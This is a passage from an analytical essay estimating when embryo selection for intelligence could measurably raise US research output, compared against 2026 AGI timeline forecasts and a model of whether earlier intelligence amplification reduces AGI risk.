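Suppose that the share of births from selected embryos jumped to 10% and stayed there, and that researchers work from age 27 to 67. For the first 27 years, none of the selected children would be researchers. After that, 10% of each year's new researchers would be selected, but only one researcher in 40 is new each year. The selected share of all researchers would therefore rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year and take another 40 years to reach 10%.

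Real uptake would be gradual, which would make the difference between new recruits and the whole workforce larger at first. The next table applies the same 40-year career to two adoption scenarios for the United States. Only people who need IVF anyway use selection in the first scenario, while fertile couples also use it in the second and can get laboratory-made eggs from about 2045.

| Year | IVF patients only: new researchers | IVF patients only: all researchers | With laboratory-made eggs: new researchers | With laboratory-made eggs: all researchers |
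| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2067 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 2077 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 2087 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

In the optimistic scenario, one in 12 new researchers in 2087 would have been selected as embryos, but only one in 66 of all researchers. The table assumes that selected people go into research at the same rate as everyone else. If they did so at twice that rate, all the percentages would roughly double. Immigration by unselected researchers would lower the percentages.

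### The top of the bell curve

A gain of a few points makes little difference to an average child, but it has a large effect on how many people reach very high scores. If selection adds *g* points to the average of a group, the share of the group above 145 is

1 − Φ((45 − *g*) / 15)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With no selection, this comes to 0.135%, or one person in 740. A gain of 5 points raises it to 0.383%, which is 2.8 times as many. A gain of 15 points raises it to 2.3%, or 17 times as many. The further out the threshold, the larger the multiple.

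| Gain | Above 145, selected children | Above 160, selected children | Above 145, whole generation, 1% selected | Above 145, whole generation, 10% selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | +0.9% | +9% |
| 5 points | 2.8 times | 3.9 times | +2% | +18% |
| 11 points | 8.7 times | 17 times | +8% | +77% |
| 15 points | 17 times | 43 times | +16% | +160% |

The numbers in the last two columns are smaller because most children are not selected. If 1% of a generation gains 5 points, that group has 2.8 times as many high scorers as it would have had otherwise, so the whole generation has about 2% more high scorers.

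These figures assume that IQ follows a bell curve even at the extremes and that selection moves the whole curve without changing its shape. The second assumption is slightly wrong because chosen embryos have more similar genetic scores than embryos picked at random, so their IQs will vary a little less. For a 5-point gain from five embryos, the narrower spread lowers the multiple from 2.8 to about 2.4.

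The parents also won't be a random sample of the population, although the table treats them as one. People who pay for IVF tend to be older, richer and better educated, and those who pay extra for intelligence scores are probably more so. Suppose their children would have had an average IQ of 107.5 without selection, with the usual spread. They would already be 4.6 times as likely as other children to score above 145. A 5-point gain would then multiply their number of high scorers by only 2.4, but it would add about nine high scorers per thousand children, compared with 2.5 per thousand among average families. At 1% adoption, the number of high scorers in the whole generation would rise by nearly 7% instead of 2%. Selection by privileged families could therefore add more to research than the same amount of selection spread evenly across the population, so the goals of more research and equal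 access may conflict.

About 4,900 of the 3.6 million Americans born each year would be expected to score above 145. The central estimate for 2050 is 22,000 selected children. With a gain of 3 points, they would include about 27 extra people above 145, or about 100 if their parents were as unusual as those in the example above. The optimistic scenario for 2060 has 308,000 selected children. If they all gained 11 points, there would be about 3,200 extra people above 145, an increase of two-thirds over the original 4,900.

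### Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom guessed at the effect on society for each combination of three levels of adoption and four strengths of selection.

| Share of births | Best of 2 (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) | Iterated selection (over 100 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.25% | Negligible for a generation; controversy matters more | The same | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs | Selected people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
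| About 10% | A slight advantage for a minority | Many of Harvard's students; their children's generation dominates intellectual professions | Selected people dominate those professions within one generation | "Posthumanity" |
| Over 90% | Far fewer learning disabilities; high scorers more than double by the second generation | More education and income; many times more high scorers by the second generation | Scores typical of eminent scientists ten or more times as common, then thousands of times | "Posthumanity" |

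The point estimates at the top of the columns are too high for today's genetic scores, but the columns still match real possibilities. Ordinary IVF, with a realistic gain of 3 points, belongs in the first column. Laboratory-made eggs, with a gain of nearly 11 points, belong in the second column, though Shulman and Bostrom put them in the third.

Their guesses mostly match what a bell curve predicts. If 10% of children gained 12 points, just over half of all people with IQs above 145 would be selected, so many Harvard students plausibly would be too. If only 0.25% gained 12 points, selected people would make up 2.5% of those above 145, which few would notice. The central estimate for 2050, 0.6% of births with a gain of 3 points, gives about 1%, which is close to the top left corner of the table.

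The last column is much more speculative. Nobody has an IQ 100 points above average on any meaningful scale, so we can't test the genetic predictions or the label "posthumanity" against experience. The "second generation" entries are also further away than they may seem. If the first large group of selected children is born around 2050, their own children would start research after 2100.

### From test scores to research

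Having more people with high test scores would add to research only if what the tests measure helps people do research. The longest-running evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. It gives the SAT to children around age 12, about five years before most people take it, and follows them for decades.

Kell et al. (2013) studied 320 participants whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in roughly the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans, and 7.5% had tenure at a research university. Robertson and colleagues compared other participants from the same study, all in the top 1%, and found that those in the top quarter of this group were roughly three times as likely to hold a patent as those in the bottom quarter. This counts against the popular idea that extra intelligence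 stops mattering above an IQ of about 120.

Some employers have acted on the same belief. Kell and colleagues report that Microsoft chose the first 20 scientists for its Beijing laboratory by giving 2,000 candidates increasingly difficult tests of IQ, mathematics and computer science.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, found a similar pattern among participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that is scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical papers and 4.5% more citations later in life. Gold medallists were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with PhDs from the ten best mathematics departments. Olympiad scores depend on training and a taste for mathematics as well as ability, so these figures can't be converted into IQ points.

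A high-scoring child may also have parents who help with homework and know professors, so ruling out the parents' influence requires comparing siblings. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) used tests that the Finnish army gives to nearly all young men. High IQ raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by almost five times as much as having a high-income father did. The effect of IQ remained when they compared brothers close in age. IQ also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

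This comparison of brothers is the most useful evidence about embryo selection, which also chooses between siblings. Its remaining weakness is that brothers' IQs differ for many reasons, including illness and schooling, and nobody has yet shown that the brother with the higher *polygenic score* goes on to invent more.

### Opportunity, institutions and personality

Many able people never get the chance to do research. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Math scores at about age eight explained less than a third of that gap. Much of the rest seemed to come from exposure to inventors, since children who grew up near many of them were more likely to become inventors themselves,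 often in the same narrow field. The researchers estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

Agarwal and Gaule found the same waste of talent across countries. Olympiad contestants from poor countries later published about a third fewer papers than contestants with the same scores from rich countries.

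This is a strong argument that better schools and scholarships could do more for research than embryo selection, and sooner. It's a weaker argument that selection would do nothing, because the children selected first will mostly have well-off parents and so the opportunities that other able children lack. In the Finnish data, IQ had a larger effect on inventing among men whose fathers had higher incomes.

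Wai, Anderson and colleagues found in *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range* that about half of the prominent Americans they studied had attended one of 34 elite institutions. These institutions may admit the most able students, or they may give their students contacts and laboratories that others don't get. To the extent that the contacts and laboratories explain the students' success, a selected child who gets into Harvard takes a place from someone who would have done almost as well with it.

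Personality matters too. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman chose about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them for life. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman tested and rejected did: Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later became the best-known donor to the Repository for Germinal Choice. This is weak evidence for the claim, often made by critics, that IQ has little to do with genius. Laureates are so rare that a group of 1,500 would be expected to include none even if high-IQ children were a hundred times as likely as others to become one. But it does show that a threshold on a single test can miss outstanding scientists. Selecting embryos for IQ would add few people with Shockley's drive or Alvarez's practical inventiveness unless the same genes also contributed to those qualities.

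### More talent and the pace of discovery

The world has far more researchers than it had in 1930, but progress has not sped up to match. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that American research productivity, meaning economic progress per unit of research effort, has halved about every 13 years. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, while the total grew enormously.

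Economists often describe this with an equation of the form

rate of progress = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*S* is research effort and *A* is the stock of knowledge. The exponent λ is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because each discovery makes the next one harder. If selection raised *S* by 1%, progress would speed up by at most 1%, and the increase would fade as *A* grew. Research productivity falls by about 5% a year, so a 1% increase in effective research effort would offset about ten weeks of that decline, and an increase of two-thirds would offset nearly ten years.

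The same history also has a more hopeful explanation. Universities expanded by hiring from further down the range of ability, while the number of exceptionally able people grew much more slowly. If breakthroughs depend mainly on those people, we would expect the number of disruptive papers to stay steady, and embryo selection would help by adding more of them to research. The evidence can't yet separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

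Two sudden arrivals of talented scientists in the United States had very different effects. After 1933, Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés drew new people into those fields and trained them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians in the same specialities then published less and often moved to worse universities. They found little sign that total output grew.

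The results probably differed because the chemists entered growing industries, while the mathematicians competed for a fixed number of university posts. Selected children would enter the workforce over decades, giving employers and governments more time to create jobs for them. But if funding doesn't grow, much of their success will come from displacing people who would have done the same work slightly less well.

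### Three dates for a measurable effect

The effect of selection could reasonably be called measurable once it has raised the number of working-age Americans with IQs above 145 by at least 1%. Research output would probably rise by less than 1%, and the change would be invisible in national statistics because funding and fashions cause much larger swings in output. Researchers would have to infer it by comparing how selected people and others of the same age fared.

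The earliest plausible date for the effect is about 2070, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance that it comes by then. To meet that date, clinics would have to start selling treatment with laboratory-made eggs in 2033 and offer it to fertile couples within about five years. The parents would also have to be well above average in intelligence, as in the example of children whose IQs would have averaged 107.5 without selection.

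The central estimate for reaching the 1% threshold is about 2085. Embryo selection by existing IVF patients could reach it around then if the parents are similarly unusual. Laboratory-made eggs could bring the date forward to between 2075 and 2080 if fertile couples get them in 2045, but the eggs may well arrive later than that.

The late date is about 2100, roughly when the effect would appear if clinics didn't offer laboratory-made eggs until 2055 and few people used selection before then. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the effect would not appear by 2100. If only IVF patients ever used selection, those patients were of average ability, and the gain stayed at 3 points, the increase would level off at 0.9%, below the threshold.

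## How do the dates compare with forecasts of AGI?

AGI will probably arrive decades before embryo selection has a measurable effect on research. The central estimate for that effect is about 2085. The medians of current AGI forecasts range from about 2027 to the 2050s, partly because the forecasts describe different milestones. Combining the two sets of dates gives roughly a 7% chance that selection has its effect first. Most of that chance comes from one forecast with a late date for AGI, and forecasters of that kind have recently underestimated AI.

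### The current forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the slow forecast, which comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Under its strict definition of AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047.

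The panel's headline year of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts' probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057.

About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus when the first "general AI system" will arrive. In the second half of 2026 their median was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and it needs general robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, finds this definition both too strict and too lax. An AI that could do most office work might fail because robotics lags behind, while one that couldn't complete a long project or have a new scientific idea might pass.

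The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, has the earliest dates. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

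Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Three months earlier, even under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research that AI can automate and how much its staff think AI speeds up their work. Most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

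METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its forecast with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It also identifies a weakness in the larger model as it stood in February. Changing one parameter, which controls whether the length of the tasks AI can finish grows faster than exponentially, could move the date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two methods that don't rely on task length (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

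AI companies mostly publish goals instead of probabilities. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September it announced it had met an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). Anthropic predicted AI comparable to Nobel laureates in most disciplines by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance.

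| Source | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 if this century; middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 if this century |
| Metaculus | Passes a long Turing test and has general robotic skills | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
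| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |

### How the forecasts have moved

In 2020 the median forecaster on Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median forecast was 2033, and later that year it was 2030. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median year for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

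According to FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 and then brought them closer in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changes of a year or two matter a great deal for AI policy, but they barely affect a comparison with 2085.

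Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September.

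Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

These errors are a good reason to put more weight on earlier dates than the panel does, though the questions were short-term, and people who misjudge a benchmark by a year may still be right about 2050.

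### A constant yearly chance

The simplest way to compare AGI with a distant date is to assume the same hazard rate, *h*, every year. Starting from 2026, the chance that AGI is still absent in year *t* is

P(no AGI by *t*) = (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 2026)

If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive by about 2049. At 5% the date is about 2040, and at 10% it is about 2033.

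Children born from embryos selected in 2026 will be 25 in 2052 and 40 in 2067. The table gives the chance that AGI still won't exist in each of those years and in 2085.

| AGI forecast | 2052 | 2067 | 2085 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 45% | 29% | 17% |
| 5% a year | 26% | 12% | 5% |
| 10% a year | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 57% | 38% | 27% |
| Metaculus | 10% | 5% | 3% |

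The experts' row multiplies their published figures by the 80% chance of AGI this century, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These results are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two separate questions. They leave a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050 and a 40% chance by 2065, and the row's other values assume a steady rate between the published years. The implied rate is 1.7% a year until 2039 and never goes much above 2.7%, so the experts' forecasts are more favourable to embryo selection than even the 3% row.

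The Metaculus row is less certain because the published figures stop at 2036. Its values come from a lognormal curve (a bell curve with a long right tail) fitted to the median and the two quartiles. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't already, instead stayed at its 2030–2036 level of about 11%, the chance that AGI still hadn't arrived would be 4% in 2052 and below 1% in 2067.

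A constant rate leaves a lot of probability on late dates because it keeps the yearly chance of AGI the same even after 20 years of progress. Many forecasters think the yearly chance should rise, because AI is getting steadily closer to a threshold and will speed up its own development as it gets there. For example, a normal distribution centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years has about the same median as a constant 5% yearly chance, but leaves less than a 0.1% chance that AGI is still absent in 2067, compared with 12% for the constant rate.

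The yearly chance of AGI implied by Metaculus forecasts falls from about 17% before March 2028 to 11% in the early 2030s, rather than staying constant. This makes sense if a long wait would be evidence that AGI is harder than it now looks. A constant rate with the same median would leave about a 19% chance of no AGI by October 2036, compared with 25% in the Metaculus forecast. Despite this longer tail, the Metaculus forecast puts less weight on the 2060s than the 5% row does, because its median is a decade earlier.

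### Combining two uncertain dates

The date at which selection affects research is uncertain too, so comparing AGI with 2085 alone could mislead. The chance that selected researchers matter first is a sum over all the years in which their effect might arrive:

P(selection first) = Σ P(effect arrives in year *t*) × P(no AGI by *t*)

Here, "the effect" means at least 1% more working-age Americans with IQs above 145. It has about a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, a 50% chance by 2085 and a 75% chance by 2100. To simplify the arithmetic, the next table groups the years into three periods. It uses the AGI figure for 2070 in the first period and for roughly the middle year in each of the other two.

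| Effect arrives | Chance | No AGI yet, 5% a year | Product | No AGI yet, expert panel | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2070 | 10% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 36% | 3.6% |
| 2070 to 2085 | 40% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 31% | 12.4% |
| 2085 to 2100 | 25% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 23% | 5.9% |

The products add up to nearly 5% with a constant rate of 5% a year, and to 22% with the panel's forecast. The remaining quarter of the probability, in which the effect comes after 2100 or never, adds nothing to these totals. The same method gives 14% with a rate of 3% a year, 0.3% with a rate of 10% a year, and 2% or 3% with the Metaculus forecast.

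At 5% a year, more than a fifth of the total comes from the one-in-ten chance that selection matters by 2070. In the panel's case, about two-thirds of the 22% comes from the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so moving all the panel's dates ten years earlier would reduce the result only to about 18%.

The 7% at the start of this section comes from giving the panel a quarter of the weight and Metaculus the rest. These weights are a judgement: Metaculus gets more because recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress, but the panel gets some because Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI and uses a definition that an AI could meet without being much use as a researcher. Equal weights would give about 12%.

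The formula also assumes that the two dates are independent, which they aren't. If AI soon speeds up biology, laboratory-made eggs may arrive early, but mostly if AGI also comes early, and the children would still take 25 years to grow up. A war or a long depression could delay both, while an international halt to AI development would delay only AGI. A more careful calculation would replace the second term with the chance of no AGI by year *t*, given that selection has its effect in that year.

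### AI already does research

AI is already doing a good deal of research, although the calculation so far assumes that research won't change until AGI arrives. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. Todd describes hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

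Mathematics is one of the fields where high test scores are most clearly linked to later achievement. Some Olympiad medallists, for example, have gone on to win Fields Medals. AI has made some of its fastest progress in a field where children born through embryo selection could have expected their largest advantage.

AI research is also changing quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an hour of an agent's work may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

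Success rates are more informative. In a November report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used $23,000 worth of agent time a day. People still choose the research questions. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

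Even so, the estimated effect of AI is much larger than that of embryo selection. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, though this is a rough figure for one company in one field. Embryo selection might give the United States 1% more people with very high IQs in 2085.

Most other sciences have changed less. Experiments on cells, patients or materials take time however clever the researcher is, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

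### The definition that matters here

For embryo selection, the important date is when one more very able person stops making much difference to research. None of the published definitions of AGI describes that point.

The panel's date could be too late. AI might do nearly all scientific work and still fall short of the best professionals in one occupation, such as negotiating or teaching, and the panel might take some years to agree that AI had met the standard. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher could be too early, because that milestone covers only AI research. Someone who designs and runs difficult laboratory experiments might remain valuable for years after it is reached.

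If human researchers in some fields stayed important for 15 years after AGI, people selected as embryos in 2026 would have the same chance of still mattering at 40 as they otherwise would at 25. Assuming a 5% chance of AGI arriving each year, their chance of still mattering at 40 would rise from 12% to 26%.

The wording of a question alone can move forecasts by decades. The researchers who gave AI a 50% chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047 gave it only a 20% chance of automating every *occupation* by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Some may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might want a human to do, and others may not have thought much about the question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely individuals disagree, since a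 single median hides both the effect of wording and the disagreement.

### What would lengthen or shorten the timelines

Technical obstacles would show up first in measurements like OpenAI's. Forecasts of AGI should move later if agents stop improving at tasks that take a person a day or more, if people have to step in as often in 2028 as they do now, or if METR repeats its study and finds that the speed-up at Anthropic has faded. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead suggested that AI's judgement and reliability might improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill and become the bottleneck. His model gave nearly a 90% chance of an automated programmer by January 2035, but he lowered that to 80% to allow for such problems.

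AGI timelines should shorten if other companies measure speed-ups as large as Anthropic's, if agents begin choosing good research questions, or if OpenAI meets its 2028 goal early. Better robots would bring forward the Metaculus date in particular and reduce the need for people in laboratories.

Governments and companies could also slow AI down deliberately. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Narrow restrictions may slow AI less than they seem to. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model at the time, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to training other models.

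A pause in AI development would have to be very long to help selected children. Suppose AGI would otherwise have a 10% chance of arriving each year. A complete two-year halt would raise the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2067 from 1.3% to 1.6%, while a 20-year halt would raise it to 11%.

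## Is faster adoption worth anything if AGI probably comes first?

Wider use of today's embryo selection, even if it came sooner, would do almost nothing to make AGI safer. Developing much stronger methods sooner might help a little. In a simple model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for genetic enhancement, having such a method five years earlier cuts the chance that AGI destroys humanity by about 2.3 percentage points. Under less favourable assumptions, the cut is about 0.1 percentage points. The benefit would be much larger if governments halted AI development for decades, but such a long halt would have serious drawbacks.

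### The children would still be at school

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will be three in late 2030, the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus. If AGI comes in 2040 instead, she will be 13. Any additional children selected because of faster adoption would be even younger. People who work on AI safety or regulation, by contrast, can affect the systems companies are building now. On this view, anyone worried about AGI should work on AI directly, or at least look for ways to enhance adults.

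Benson-Tilsen concedes that germline methods, which choose or change the genes of future children, are almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he still thinks too few people work on them. In his *FAQ* he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification. If every donor correctly decides that AI safety matters more and gives everything to it, the second-best cause gets nothing. One commenter replied that short AI timelines have no effect on this research, because law and stigma already prevent it. Benson-Tilsen answered that tens of people had told him short timelines were a main reason they stayed out of the field.

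Benson-Tilsen also sees no good case for putting the probability of AGI within 15 years above about 80%, because he thinks today's AI gets most of its skill by copying what people have written. It needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, and he thinks it is poor at forming new concepts. This argument is harder to make now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, whose answers it could not have copied. He says he never doubted that AI could prove theorems, but he doesn't name an achievement short of AGI that would change his mind.

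His next argument is for people who do expect AGI soon. If AGI is five years away and alignment (building AI whose goals are good for people) is extremely hard, almost nothing anyone does now will help, so effort matters more in the less likely case where AGI comes late. He compares solving alignment in 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in 15 years. The argument depends heavily on alignment being that hard. Someone who thinks it is merely difficult should draw the opposite conclusion and concentrate on the next few years, when the work is most urgent.

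Finally, he supports a pause in AI development but asks what it would be for, comparing a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. More intelligent people might solve alignment, find a way to keep a ban in force, or produce enough medical and material progress that fewer people want to gamble on AGI.

### The 2022 model

Benson-Tilsen put numbers on the value of speed in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, a 2022 blog post. Suppose a plan would prevent AGI from destroying the world, and that one can start it in year *s*₁ or later, in year *s*₂. Starting early helps only if AGI would have arrived in the gap between the two finishing dates:

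benefit = Σ P(plan takes *t* years) × P(AGI ruin between years *t* + *s*₁ and *t* + *s*₂)

"AGI ruin" means that AGI arrives and destroys humanity's future. In his main example, the plan starts when someone creates a strong method of amplifying intelligence. The amplified people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years, while they are growing up. They then go through ten successive stages of research, which take an average of two years each. The plan takes 40 years on average, though it can take much more or less. He sets the chance of AGI ruin at 5% per year.

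If the method existed today, the plan would finish before AGI about 13.5% of the time. That falls to 10.4% if the method is five years away and 8.1% if it is ten years away, so starting in five years instead of ten raises the chance by 2.3 percentage points. Even in the model that the plan's supporters cite, AGI comes first about nine times in ten for any of these start dates.

### Changing the assumptions

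The table shows how much the risk of ruin falls when the method arrives five years sooner. Unless a row gives other dates, the method arrives in five years instead of ten.

| Assumptions | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, 5% a year | 2.3 points |
| 3% a year | 3.7 points |
| 10% a year | 0.4 points |
| 80% chance of AGI within 15 years, then 5% a year | 1.0 point |
| 90% chance of AGI within 15 years, then 5% a year | 0.5 points |
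| 5% a year, method arrives in 2055 instead of 2060 | 0.7 points |
| 80% within 15 years, one AGI in five is ruinous, amplified people succeed half the time | 0.1 points |

The assumption of a constant yearly chance of AGI is the easiest to question, since many forecasters put most of the risk in the next 15 years. The plan can't finish before year 25, so those 15 years affect the result only through the chance that AGI doesn't arrive during them. The original model puts that chance at 46%. Lowering it to 20% cuts the benefit to 1.0 point. The result hardly changes if the yearly chance of AGI then falls to 2% instead of staying at 5%, because the plan would have more time to finish but any particular five years would matter less.

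The original model also assumes that AGI is certain to be ruinous unless the plan finishes first. If the chance of ruin were only one in five, the benefit would fall to a fifth. The model further assumes a 93% chance that the amplified people solve alignment within 50 years of the method's creation. Benson-Tilsen calls this figure arguably optimistic and says readers should scale the answer down to account for both assumptions.

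He also assumes that the date of AGI and the progress of the plan are independent. AI could speed up the biological research but not how fast children grow up, so even if it produced a finished method tomorrow, the plan would have only a 13.5% chance of succeeding before AGI arrives.

In a world of about 8 billion people, reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to saving 8 million lives in expectation, which is why people in this field take small probabilities seriously. But the same multiplication makes any project that slightly reduces extinction risk look excellent. It would be more useful to compare faster adoption with other uses of the money, but nobody has good numbers for that comparison.

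### Strong amplification and today's test

Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" amplification to mean gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, compared with about 3 from choosing among five embryos. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong methods technically possible within five to ten years. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future.) He adds that the children would then have to grow up, uptake would be slow at first, and regulators would be an obstacle. His guess is much earlier than the dates in this forecast, which are about 2040 for laboratory-made eggs in clinics and later still for iterated selection.

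Faster adoption of the current test has a far smaller effect. Suppose it moved the central estimate of when there will be 1% more Americans with IQs above 145 from 2085 to 2080. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, the increase would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to come before AGI. If those extra people improved the odds of solving alignment by one percentage point, which is generous, the risk of ruin would fall by about one part in 7,000. The best argument for today's embryo selection is its benefit to the children and their parents. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks society should mostly judge the technology on those grounds, partly because having children to solve a problem treats them as tools.

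Sales of today's test might still help indirectly, by funding better genetic scores and getting doctors and regulators used to embryo selection. No one knows how much sooner that would bring strong methods. The main technical obstacle is growing healthy eggs, and sales of embryo tests do little to remove it.

### Small effects and large gains

A commenter on the *FAQ* objects that geneticists have measured only small, local effects. The commenter argues that adding hundreds of these effects together assumes they don't interfere with one another or cause harm in combination, and that testing this assumption would take decades. Physicists could trust their equations when they sent a rocket somewhere new, but the commenter thinks geneticists can't extrapolate with the same confidence.

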